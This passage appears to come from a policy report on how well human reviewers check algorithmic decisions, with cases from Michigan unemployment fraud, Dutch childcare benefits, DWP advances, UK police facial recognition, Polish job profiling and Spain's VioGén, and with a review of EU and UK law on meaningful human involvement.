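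Honest workers could easily have mismatched records. In a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the system spread a worker's earnings evenly over each quarter. A woman might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other seven. Averaging would make it look as if she earned $500 in each of those seven weeks and didn't report it. The claimants also alleged that the system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated failure to reply as a sign of fraud.

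The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), 93% of the findings in the first batch were wrong. A Guardian article in the AI Incident Database put the size of that batch at 22,427. The agency then turned to cases in which staff had played some part, which allows a rare comparison:

| Who made the finding | Findings | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
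|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| Computer with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Robert Charette published both error rates in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018, and testimony to the Maryland General Assembly also gives the first. Both are false discovery rates.

We cannot conclude that involving staff halved the error rate, because the agency did not choose at random which cases staff would handle, and the two sets may have differed from the start. For example, if staff were more likely to handle the cases of workers who answered the questionnaire, the computer-only cases would include more people who never knew about the accusation. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) also describes the second set vaguely, as cases that the computer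 had identified but that had "some level of staff involvement", which could mean that an official weighed the evidence or merely processed the file.

At least part of the difference probably came from staff receiving stronger cases. Suppose the flags they received were as bad as those behind the automatic findings, with 85 of every 100 wrong, and they upheld all 15 correct ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they would have had to uphold only about 12 of the wrong flags and clear the other 73. Staff would have had to be remarkably good reviewers to catch 86% of the errors.

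The boundary between computer-only findings and those with staff involvement is also uncertain. In May 2017 the agency counted more than 20,000 computer-only findings and roughly 28,000 with staff involvement. In a later count, the number of computer-only findings was about twice as high, and the number with staff involvement was more than 5,000 lower. Reviewers may have reclassified some cases as they looked more closely at what staff had done.

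The comparison still supports two conclusions. Computer-only findings were so unreliable that the agency was right to stop them, and an official's involvement did not guarantee that a finding was correct, since nearly 10,000 of the findings with staff involvement were wrong. The error rates do not show whether the mistakes affected some groups more than others.

Those affected waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan, 2024). Another Michigan department has since given staff an AI tool for checking food aid cases. Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that employees use it to review cases line by line before the state pays. The department wants to check more cases because a new federal law makes states with higher payment error rates bear more of the cost. Staff are involved from the start this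 time, but how much they can correct will depend on how long they have for each case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay large amounts of childcare benefit. From 2013 its benefits office used a risk classification model trained on past examples of correct and incorrect claims. The model gave each claim a risk score, and an official manually reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the official received no information about why a claim had scored highly.

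Unlike DWP's staff, the Dutch officials knew that a claim was high-risk, but they did not know why, which made the review harder to do well. A claim might score highly because the stated childcare hours looked implausible, which the official could check with the childcare provider, or because the parent was not Dutch, which was no evidence of an error. An official who knew the reason could investigate the first claim and disregard the second claim's score. Without the reason, the official had to treat both claims as suspicious and search each file for something wrong.

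The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the office's model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator. Officials had also used nationality when they looked for organised fraud. After suspecting some Ghanaian applicants, for example, they requested data on all Ghanaian applicants. The authority concluded that both practices were unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the office had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

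The model and the officials therefore shared a bias. Reviewers are unlikely to correct an algorithm for treating foreigners as suspicious if their own office does the same in manual investigations. However, the authority was examining whether the use of data was lawful, and it did not measure how often reviewers cleared foreign and Dutch applicants with the same score. Without those rates, one cannot say whether review widened the gap.

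The Dutch parliament's first inquiry considered more than the model. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), found that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. Officials had treated whole groups of parents as suspects without properly assessing each one. In the best-known case, they stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. That suspicion came from an investigation of the agency, not from the families' risk scores.

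The repayment rules made any error much more harmful. For years the office demanded the whole year's benefit back if a parent could not account for a small part of the costs. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €100 might have to return all of it. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until 2019. Even an unbiased reviewer who followed the rules exactly could therefore ruin a family financially over a missing receipt.

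A second parliamentary inquiry, which covered Dutch fraud policy more widely, reached a similar conclusion in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law", 2024) and warned that such a scandal could happen again. Both inquiries are strong evidence that a biased algorithm was only one of several causes of the harm, but they cannot show how much each cause contributed. Some families came under suspicion through the model and others through an official's investigation, and the same harsh repayment rule applied to both.

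### Britain's defence of a human decision

DWP defends its advances model mainly by arguing that a person always decides. It calls this "the ultimate safeguard" in its 2025 fairness assessment, which also uses the staff's decisions to judge whether the model is fair. DWP compares how often the model flags requests from a group with how often staff then decline the flagged requests. If both figures are higher than for the comparison group, or both are lower, it takes this as a sign that the model is working well. The comparison group is people aged 35 to 44 when DWP assesses age, and single claimants and people who reported no illness when it assesses other characteristics.

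| Group | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that staff decline a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest problem concerns older claimants. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but staff were much less likely to decline the older group's requests. For people aged 66 and over, the relative chance of a flag was 49, though they made up only 0.1% of the data. DWP accepted that the model was working less well than expected for older groups.

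DWP's test can also miss a disparity. Let *R* be a group's relative chance of a flag, *r* its relative chance of refusal after a flag, and *p* the share of flagged requests that staff decline in the comparison group. If staff decide correctly, then

relative false positive share = *R* × (1 − *rp*)/(1 − *p*).

DWP's figures are ratios, so *p* cannot be worked out from them. If *p* were 30%, the model would have wrongly flagged people aged 55 to 65 about 3.3 times as often per head as those aged 35 to 44. It would also have wrongly flagged couples about 10% more often than single people, although DWP counted the result for couples as good because both ratios were below 1. The model would have wrongly flagged couples more often than single people at any *p* above about 21%.

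All this assumes that staff decide correctly, but DWP counts a flag as correct whenever they refuse the request, even wrongly. Suppose 30 of every 100 flagged requests are fraudulent in both the younger and older groups. Staff refuse all of these, but because they distrust young people, they also refuse six honest requests from the younger group. Flagged requests from younger claimants are then 1.2 times as likely to be refused (36/30), almost exactly the published figure for people aged 16 to 24. The figures don't show that this happened, but DWP's test could not detect it if it did.

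An earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, had found statistically significant disparities in both flags and outcomes for every characteristic it covered. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* lists these as age, disability, marital status and nationality. In the 2025 assessment, DWP measured only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions. DWP therefore could not tell whether the model or the staff treated people differently by race or sex. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

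### The burden of being flagged

Critics object that a flag can harm a claimant whatever the official decides. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee had repeatedly warned that machine learning could delay or reduce legitimate claims, perhaps for some groups more than others. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* quotes the committee as saying that DWP had "not yet done enough" to understand the technology's impact.

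The objection was strongest when DWP suspended flagged claims automatically. *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reports that claims used to go on hold while officials investigated. Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs that the department had changed this policy after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. Before the change, a person made the final decision, but honest claimants had already gone without money by then.

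DWP now says the median delay is only a day, no longer than for requests that other fraud controls select. This fairly answers the claim that flags routinely cause long delays. But the median is a poor guide to the longest waits, which matter because an advance is meant for people who cannot pay their bills. Non-UK nationals are also more likely to be delayed, because the model flags them more than twice as often as UK nationals and staff cannot undo a referral.

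DWP withholds the scale of the model's use from its public record, so it is unclear how many honest claimants wait. Staff rejected 7,000 requests over three years. If that was 30% of flagged requests, they approved about 16,000 after review, but if it was 5%, they approved about 133,000.

The benefit to weigh against this burden is modest. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that auditors had found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims for advances, worth £98 million to £147 million, in the online service's first year and a half. By 2024–25, DWP put annual fraud and error on advances at no more than £60 million. DWP's permanent secretary, its most senior official, credited the wider set of controls with preventing much more fraud than the model, which directly saved less than £5 million. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall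 that she questioned whether the tool was proportionate given the small saving. The direct saving may understate the model's value if it also deters fraud, but DWP would need separate evidence of that.

### Choosing claims to review

DWP has since begun testing a model for another purpose, choosing existing claims for a Targeted Case Review. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes these reviews as checks that people are getting the correct amount of Universal Credit. They can reveal that a claimant is receiving too little as well as too much. A review differs from a fraud investigation, which begins with a suspicion that someone has cheated, but it can have similar consequences. CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* notes that DWP recovers overpayments and may seek a penalty or prosecution.

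In December 2024 a minister told parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select these reviews, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024). The October 2026 denial that DWP uses machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation was a reply to the MP Ben Spencer. He had asked how many claims such models referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals staff upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The answer, published by UK Parliament, gave none of these figures.

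The following month, the permanent secretary gave the Public Accounts Committee evidence about a live test of a model that helps choose claims for review. This does not contradict the October answer, which denied only direct referral for fraud investigation, because the test selects claims for an accuracy check. The advances model does neither of these things. However, a claimant whom a model selects for review could still face a penalty if the review finds a problem, and the October answer does not rule this out.

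IBTimes UK reports researchers' warnings that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. DWP's promise that staff will make all the decisions offers less protection in reviews than it does for advances. A review can demand much more of a claimant than a day's wait, and a claimant whose payments were correct must still go through it before an official confirms that. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a woman with a history of suicidal thoughts describes the harm that repeated reviews did to her. Her account does not link those reviews to the model, and one person's experience cannot show how reviews usually go.

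## Facial recognition and the officers who check matches

A DWP employee who doubts a flag can read the claimant's documents or phone the claimant. A police employee who doubts a facial recognition match starts with the two photographs the software has just compared, which it matched because the faces look alike. New information usually comes in only later, when a detective investigates the person the software suggested.

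### From a probe image to an arrest

In a retrospective search, police try to identify someone from an existing picture, such as a still from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of laboratory tests describes how this works on the Police National Database, which forces across the UK share. Police submit the picture, called the probe image, and software from Cognitec compares it with about 19 million photographs of people in custody.

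The software scores how closely each photograph resembles the probe and returns those that score above a threshold. If the best three scores are 0.91, 0.84 and 0.79, a threshold of 0.8 returns two candidates and a threshold of 0.9 returns one. The higher threshold exposes fewer innocent people to suspicion. But if the offender scored 0.84, perhaps because the CCTV image is blurred, the search misses them at the higher threshold.

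A specially trained operator then compares the faces by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer looks at the images again and considers the other information in the case. Police rules treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, so officers must look for something else that links the candidate to the crime before acting on the match.

A high rejection rate is weak evidence of careful review. If a search returns ten people, at least nine of them are innocent, so even operators who do the job badly will reject most candidates. A better test is a list that does not contain the offender, who may never have been arrested. The operator should then reject everyone, but an operator who assumes the offender must be on the list will choose the closest lookalike.

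The value of an officer's check also depends on what the officer accepts as corroboration. Phone records that place the candidate near the crime are useful because they are independent of the candidate's face. A history of arrests is much less useful, because the database consists of people whom police have detained, so almost every candidate will have one. An eyewitness's choice of the candidate from a set of photographs is also weaker evidence than it seems. The software chose the candidate for resembling the offender, so even a witness who remembers the offender's face accurately could easily pick the lookalike.

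Who is in the database can also create a disparity between groups. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the database will contain photographs of more innocent Black people. They will then come up as candidates more often, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

### Why a close lookalike is hard to reject

Suppose that one person in 100,000 resembles the offender closely enough to fool a trained operator. If police showed the operator eight random people, the group would include such a lookalike only about once in 12,500 tries. A database of ten million people would contain about 100 lookalikes, and the software is designed to find faces like theirs.

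The operator is therefore likely to go wrong in the same cases as the software. Sele and Chugunova's reviewers, who also had only the information the model had, made its predictions slightly worse. Operators might do better, since a person may notice a scar or the shape of an ear that the software gives too little weight. But a second check of the same photographs adds less protection than one might expect. If two officers each wrongly accept 30% of lookalikes, only 9% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% do when the same faces fool both. This limits the protection a legal rule can provide by requiring two people to verify a match.

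Experiments confirm that the comparison is difficult even for people who make it for a living. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White and colleagues (2015) asked people to find a target among candidates that software had selected from a large database of passport photographs. Participants got more than half of the adult cases wrong. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Practice alone therefore does not seem to be enough, and the value of the police safeguard depends on whether training brings operators closer to the examiners' accuracy than to the passport officers'.

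A displayed match can also change how people judge the faces. In *Human-algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin had 376 volunteers rate the similarity of pairs of faces. They told some volunteers that a computer or another human had already judged each pair to show the same person or different people. These labels shifted the ratings by about one step on the scale, and a computer's label had the same influence as a human's. Dutch members of the public similarly followed algorithms and experts about equally often.

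The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces a match, but not how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones. Someone who normally requires a likeness of 7 out of 10 might accept 6 after seeing the label "same", and would then confirm more true matches but also more lookalikes. Every candidate on a police operator's screen has already passed the software's threshold, and knowing this may affect the operator in the same way as a "same" label.

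In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2023) showed people the decisions of a system that was over 90% accurate. Across five experiments, these participants did better than people working alone but worse than the system alone. They overruled many correct decisions and often left wrong ones in place, even when the system erred only on pairs that people find easy. This is automation bias, because participants could have seen from the photographs that the system was wrong. However, they could only accept or reject a decision on one pair of faces, whereas a detective can also check an alibi.

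People make more mistakes recognizing faces of another race than faces of their own. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) reviewed experiments on this and found that people were about 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen before if it belonged to someone of another race. The effect could be smaller in police searches, because an operator has both photographs on the screen and does not rely on memory. If it carries over, white operators will be worse at rejecting Black or Asian lookalikes than white ones.

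### Laboratory tests of the British system

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. At the setting police used, searches returned a match more than 99% of the time when the person in the probe image was in the database. The software was also more likely at that setting to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results, though the Home Office says this happened only "in a limited set of circumstances".

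The Home Office's summary gives no error rates by group. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports the rates below, but they applied "at certain settings" and may not describe everyday police searches. A false positive here is normally a search that returns at least one candidate when the person in the probe image is not in the database.

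| Person in the probe image | False positives | Per 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

The average for Black people combines very different rates for women and men. *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, puts the rate for Black women at 9.9%. The rate for Black men must therefore be well below the 5.5% average.

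These figures differ from the false positive rates for benefits flags because the table records the race of the person in the probe image, who is often the offender. The person harmed is the lookalike, who usually belongs to the same group. An innocent Black person's risk also depends on how often police search for Black suspects and how many other Black people in the database could be mistaken for those suspects.

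Other software besides Cognitec's also has large gaps in accuracy between groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites research, covered by the Federation of American Scientists, on the best-performing system as of March 2025. That system's false positive rate for women over 65 from West Africa was 358 times its rate for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe. These groups are narrow, so the gap between broad racial groups would probably be smaller, but the result shows that high average accuracy does not guarantee similar accuracy for everyone.

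The size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches were presumably correct, so the forces had reason to want them. But Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

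With the lower threshold, fairness depends on people removing the extra errors. The Home Office argues that they do, because a trained user and an investigating officer must assess every possible match. It reports that the police are confident these practices "protect the public from the identified bias". But the laboratory tested only the software, so its results cannot support this claim. They only indicate how much the operators have to correct.

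If the rates in the table apply, reviewers have to be almost perfect. If police run 10,000 searches for white suspects and 10,000 for Black suspects, none of whom are in the database, and reviewers reject 95% of the wrong results in both groups, about 28 of the searches for Black suspects still lead police to the wrong person, compared with 0.2 of those for white suspects. Reviewers would have to reject 99.3% of the wrong results for Black suspects to bring that number down to 4, the number for white suspects before any review. Even the specialist examiners in White and colleagues' experiment were far less accurate than that, although their errors included missing the right person as well as choosing the wrong one.

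A better algorithm would reduce the disparity before anyone reviews the matches. The laboratory also tested a replacement from Idemia. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of those tests, the Idemia algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation. This is a more dependable remedy than asking operators to judge some groups' matches more strictly. However, the police can change the settings nationally as a matter of operational policy, and the forces that objected to a strict threshold on the old system might object again if the new one gives them too few leads.

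### What inspectors and the data regulator found

The Home Office also asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to examine how forces were using retrospective searches. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to CaraComp's account of them, police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That is far above the 14% at the stricter threshold, so most forces were probably still using a more permissive setting.

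The inspectors found that some officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without enough other checks. Officers did not always corroborate matches as required, which contradicts the assurance that established practice protects the public. The finding does not show how often the checks failed, or whether they failed more often for Black and Asian suspects. But the inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly, so careless checking will harm those groups more even if officers are equally careless about everyone.

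Officers can rely too heavily on a match without showing automation bias. An officer who arrests someone despite a solid alibi is ignoring evidence that the match is wrong, but one who never asks about an alibi has no such evidence to ignore. Practice in comparing faces would do little for an officer who never asks. It would help more if a supervisor refused to authorise an arrest until the file contained independent evidence.

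Forces also failed to log some of their searches. If a suspect's file does not mention the search, the suspect cannot challenge the match, and the force cannot learn from a match that turns out to be wrong. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which exposes the people in them to the risk of a false match.

In 2025 the same inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and not to close an investigation before comparing any images with the available databases, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025). Following this advice could make enforcement more consistent. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *joint assurance review retrospective facial search* (2025) reports that the Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches on the national database in 2023–24, while Police Scotland ran 3,813. London has less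 than twice Scotland's population. Differences in crime and in the supply of CCTV may explain part of this gap, but a suspect's chance of being searched for seems to depend a good deal on where the crime took place. Searching in every case would make that chance more equal, but it would also produce more lookalikes for operators and detectives to reject.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached similar conclusions about retrospective searches through audits. In March 2026 its *why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) described audits that included retrospective searches in Leicestershire and live facial recognition in Essex, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Essex Police had paused its live deployments before the audit because it had found possible problems with accuracy and bias. By August the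 ICO had audited five forces. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that compliance was inconsistent and weaker for retrospective than for live use. The audits covered data protection matters such as record-keeping and retention, and did not measure how well operators recognise a false match.

Live facial recognition has one advantage for the officer checking a match, who can stop the person and ask who they are. The force can therefore quickly find out whether an alert was right. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct. The ten errors were 0.0003% of the faces scanned but about 0.5% of the alerts, and an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the second figure. The correct alerts led to 962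 arrests, so officers did not arrest everyone the system correctly recognised.

The Metropolitan Police has also begun a pilot in which officers use a phone to photograph and check the faces of people they have stopped and cannot otherwise identify. The picture should be better than a CCTV still, and the officer can also check the person's identity by asking for a bank card or ringing a relative. But the same officer may take the photograph, judge the match and decide what to do next within a few minutes.

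### Arrests after a false match

By November 2025, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to police chiefs' documents cited by Liberty Investigates. The following month, the police and crime commissioners, who oversee local forces, responded to the laboratory's findings by accepting that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but they put this down to luck rather than design (APCC, 2025).

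Within three months, a case became public in which police had arrested Alvi Choudhury, an Asian man, for a burglary 100 miles away after a false match. Thames Valley Police told Liberty Investigates that the decision to arrest him had also followed a human visual assessment, the check that the Home Office relies on. His solicitor, Gould (2026), argues in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the luck the commissioners had described has run out. Gould represents one side, but the force's own account is enough to show that a visual check does not guarantee a correct match. Although the distance did not prove that Choudhury was innocent, it gave officers an obvious reason to ask where he had been at the time of the burglary before they arrested him.

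*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the arrests in Jacksonville, Florida, to a more basic error, in which officers treated search results as probable cause, the standard of evidence American police need for an arrest. A resemblance found by searching a large database should not meet that standard. If the database contains 100 people who look as much like the offender as the suspect does, the likeness alone gives a chance of at most about 1 in 100 that the suspect is the right person. Nearly all the evidence for an arrest must therefore come from elsewhere, but officers who treat the search result as probable cause can make the arrest without looking for it.

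Better checks would not satisfy some opponents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, considers the technology too dangerous and invasive for police to use, whether or not it is accurate (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). This objection also applies to correct matches, so it would remain even if perfect review eliminated the wrongful arrests.

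### What the rejected matches would show

Dividing the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches understates how often reviewers fail. One arrest in 291,341 searches would be an error rate of about 0.0003%, but most searches don't test reviewers, because they return nobody or include the right person. Some wrongful arrests are also unknown. A suspect may never learn that facial recognition led the police to them, and police may drop a case without recording that the match was wrong. Known arrests also exclude people whom police questioned but did not arrest, and nobody knows how many there have been.

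The two invented forces below have the same public record, although one has much better reviewers.

| | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that returned only innocent people | 1,000 | 10 |
| Operator rejected everyone | 980 | 4 |
| Investigating officer cleared the suspect | 16 | 2 |
| Wrongful arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Wrongful arrests that became public | 1 | 1 |

Reviewers in Force A stopped 99.6% of the errors, and those in Force B stopped 60%. A newspaper would find one wrongful arrest in each. Force A's main problem is its software or its threshold, and changing those could help innocent people most. Force B's software rarely makes errors, but its reviewers accept far too many of those errors.

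Records of rejected matches would let researchers tell the two apart. The records would need to include searches in which the operator rejected every candidate, cases the detective later dropped, and the reason in each case. If forces also recorded the race and sex of the people involved, researchers could check whether operators reject false matches equally often for every group. They could also give several operators the same candidate list to measure inconsistency, which they cannot measure from arrest counts.

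Rejections alone would not show that operators judge matches well, because an operator may reject the right person. An operator who rejected every match would never cause a wrongful arrest but would also miss every offender. Forces could measure both kinds of error by mixing in test searches with known answers, some with the right person on the list and some without. The test searches would have to look like ordinary ones, since operators who recognised them would probably take extra care.

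In November 2026 the Home Office announced an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (*Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). Unless forces start logging their searches properly, the watchdog will know which software they use and how many people they arrest, but not how many false matches their operators accept.

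## Override records and the legal test of meaningful review

An agency's legal duties can depend on how much its reviewers actually do. European and British law gives people more protection when a machine alone makes an important decision about them than when an official takes a meaningful part in it. Agencies' most common figure on their reviewers is the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject.

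### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition, so an agency can breach it even if nobody complains. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. The third exception matters most for public enforcement, because the regulation's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. A law that authorises such decisions must let people ask for human intervention, give their side and challenge the result. A separate directive puts similar limits on the police.

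An agency can't avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the computer produces. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but adds that nobody has fully defined "meaningful".

The Court of Justice of the European Union came close to the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them, and the applicant could not get an explanation from the lender, which generally doesn't know how the score was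 calculated.

The same reasoning might apply to a public agency whose officials nearly always act on a flag. But, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling rested on a factual finding that banks refused almost everyone with an insufficient score. That finding is weaker evidence than it seems that the scores influenced the banks, because a bank that checked every applicant's accounts itself might also refuse nearly everyone with a poor score. The gap in explanations is also smaller when an agency runs its own model.

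Article 22 may change. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would move it away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the change.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The Act permits most solely automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. It sets no minimum override rate. A DWP employee who looks afresh at a request for an advance, without seeing the score, is probably meaningfully involved in refusing it. Nobody is involved in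 flagging the request, but the typical delay of one day may not be significant enough to trigger these rights.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, proposes a stricter approach in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, though not as an interpretation of the law. Under this approach, an organisation should presume that a system is automated if operators rely heavily on its recommendations. The paper also defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would fail that standard, although they rejected 18% of recommendations.

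### What the AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of high-risk systems, including many that agencies use in policing, migration and public benefits. *Article 14*, as published online by the European Commission, requires a system's provider to make it possible for reviewers to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. These are duties to equip reviewers, so a system could come with a clear screen, a warning and an override button while its users still approve every wrong flag.

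These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported the agreement in May on a new timetable. According to *Article 14*, an annotated text of the provision, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include most enforcement systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I.

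Article 14 has a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The system's automatic logs can be enough to record their checks. The logs would show that two people had confirmed the match, but not whether the same resemblance had misled them both.

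The rule also lets EU or national lawmakers waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A country could therefore drop the safeguard for the searches in which a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest. The rest of Article 14 would still apply.

### Low override rates in Poland and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The profile determined what help they could get and what the job centre could demand of them, and people in the second profile could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate. The profile was based on 24 questions. The system filled in eight answers from its records, and a caseworker filled in the other sixteen during an interview. The caseworker could then change the profile, but had to justify the change.

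Polish caseworkers rarely overrode the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics showing overrides in just under 1 in 100 cases. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which covers a longer period, puts corrections below 4%. Caseworkers were often critical of the algorithm, but AlgorithmWatch reports that they lacked time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. Warning them about automation bias would not have solved either problem. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, argues that research has concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected conditions like these.

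The override rate also missed some of the disagreement. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff worked around the system without openly correcting it, some of them through the answers they entered. For example, a caseworker who thought a man belonged in the second profile could choose a more favourable answer about his readiness to work. The system would then put him there, and the record would show that the caseworker had agreed with it.

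Practice also differed between offices. In many, the computer effectively decided, while in others staff treated its result as one part of a wider assessment. The same person might have received different help in another town, even though the formula was national. It is also unclear what a correct profile would have been. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile, and later changed the target to 70%, which had more to do with budgets than with people's needs.

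Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 because the government had specified the data the system used in a regulation, when parliament should have done so in a statute. The court did not base its ruling on weak review. The government then decided to scrap the system by December 2019.

Spain's VioGén system helps police protect women who report abuse by a partner or former partner. Officers question the woman, and the software rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme, which affects the protection she gets. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, says officers can raise the rating but keep it in 95% of cases. Officials also gave a figure of about 95% in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). But reframetech, a German project on algorithms,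 traces the figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe recent practice. The government also announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

Some of this agreement may be justified. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2017 study that measured the system's accuracy at between 0.658 and 0.8, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Given one woman who suffered further abuse and one who did not, VioGén would have rated the first at higher risk between 66% and 80% of the time. Officers who often agree with such a tool are not necessarily being careless, but it makes enough mistakes that officers need to look for them.

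The New York Times found that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. How badly this reflects on the software and the officers depends on how many women get those ratings. Eticas says 45% of cases are rated negligible. If another 30% were rated low, three quarters of the women would account for 56% of the killings, and the remaining quarter would have been more than twice as likely to be killed as the women rated negligible or low. Protection may also have saved some of the women with high ratings, which would make the ratings look less accurate than they were. Judging the officers would require knowing what they had learned about each woman and whether it contradicted her rating.

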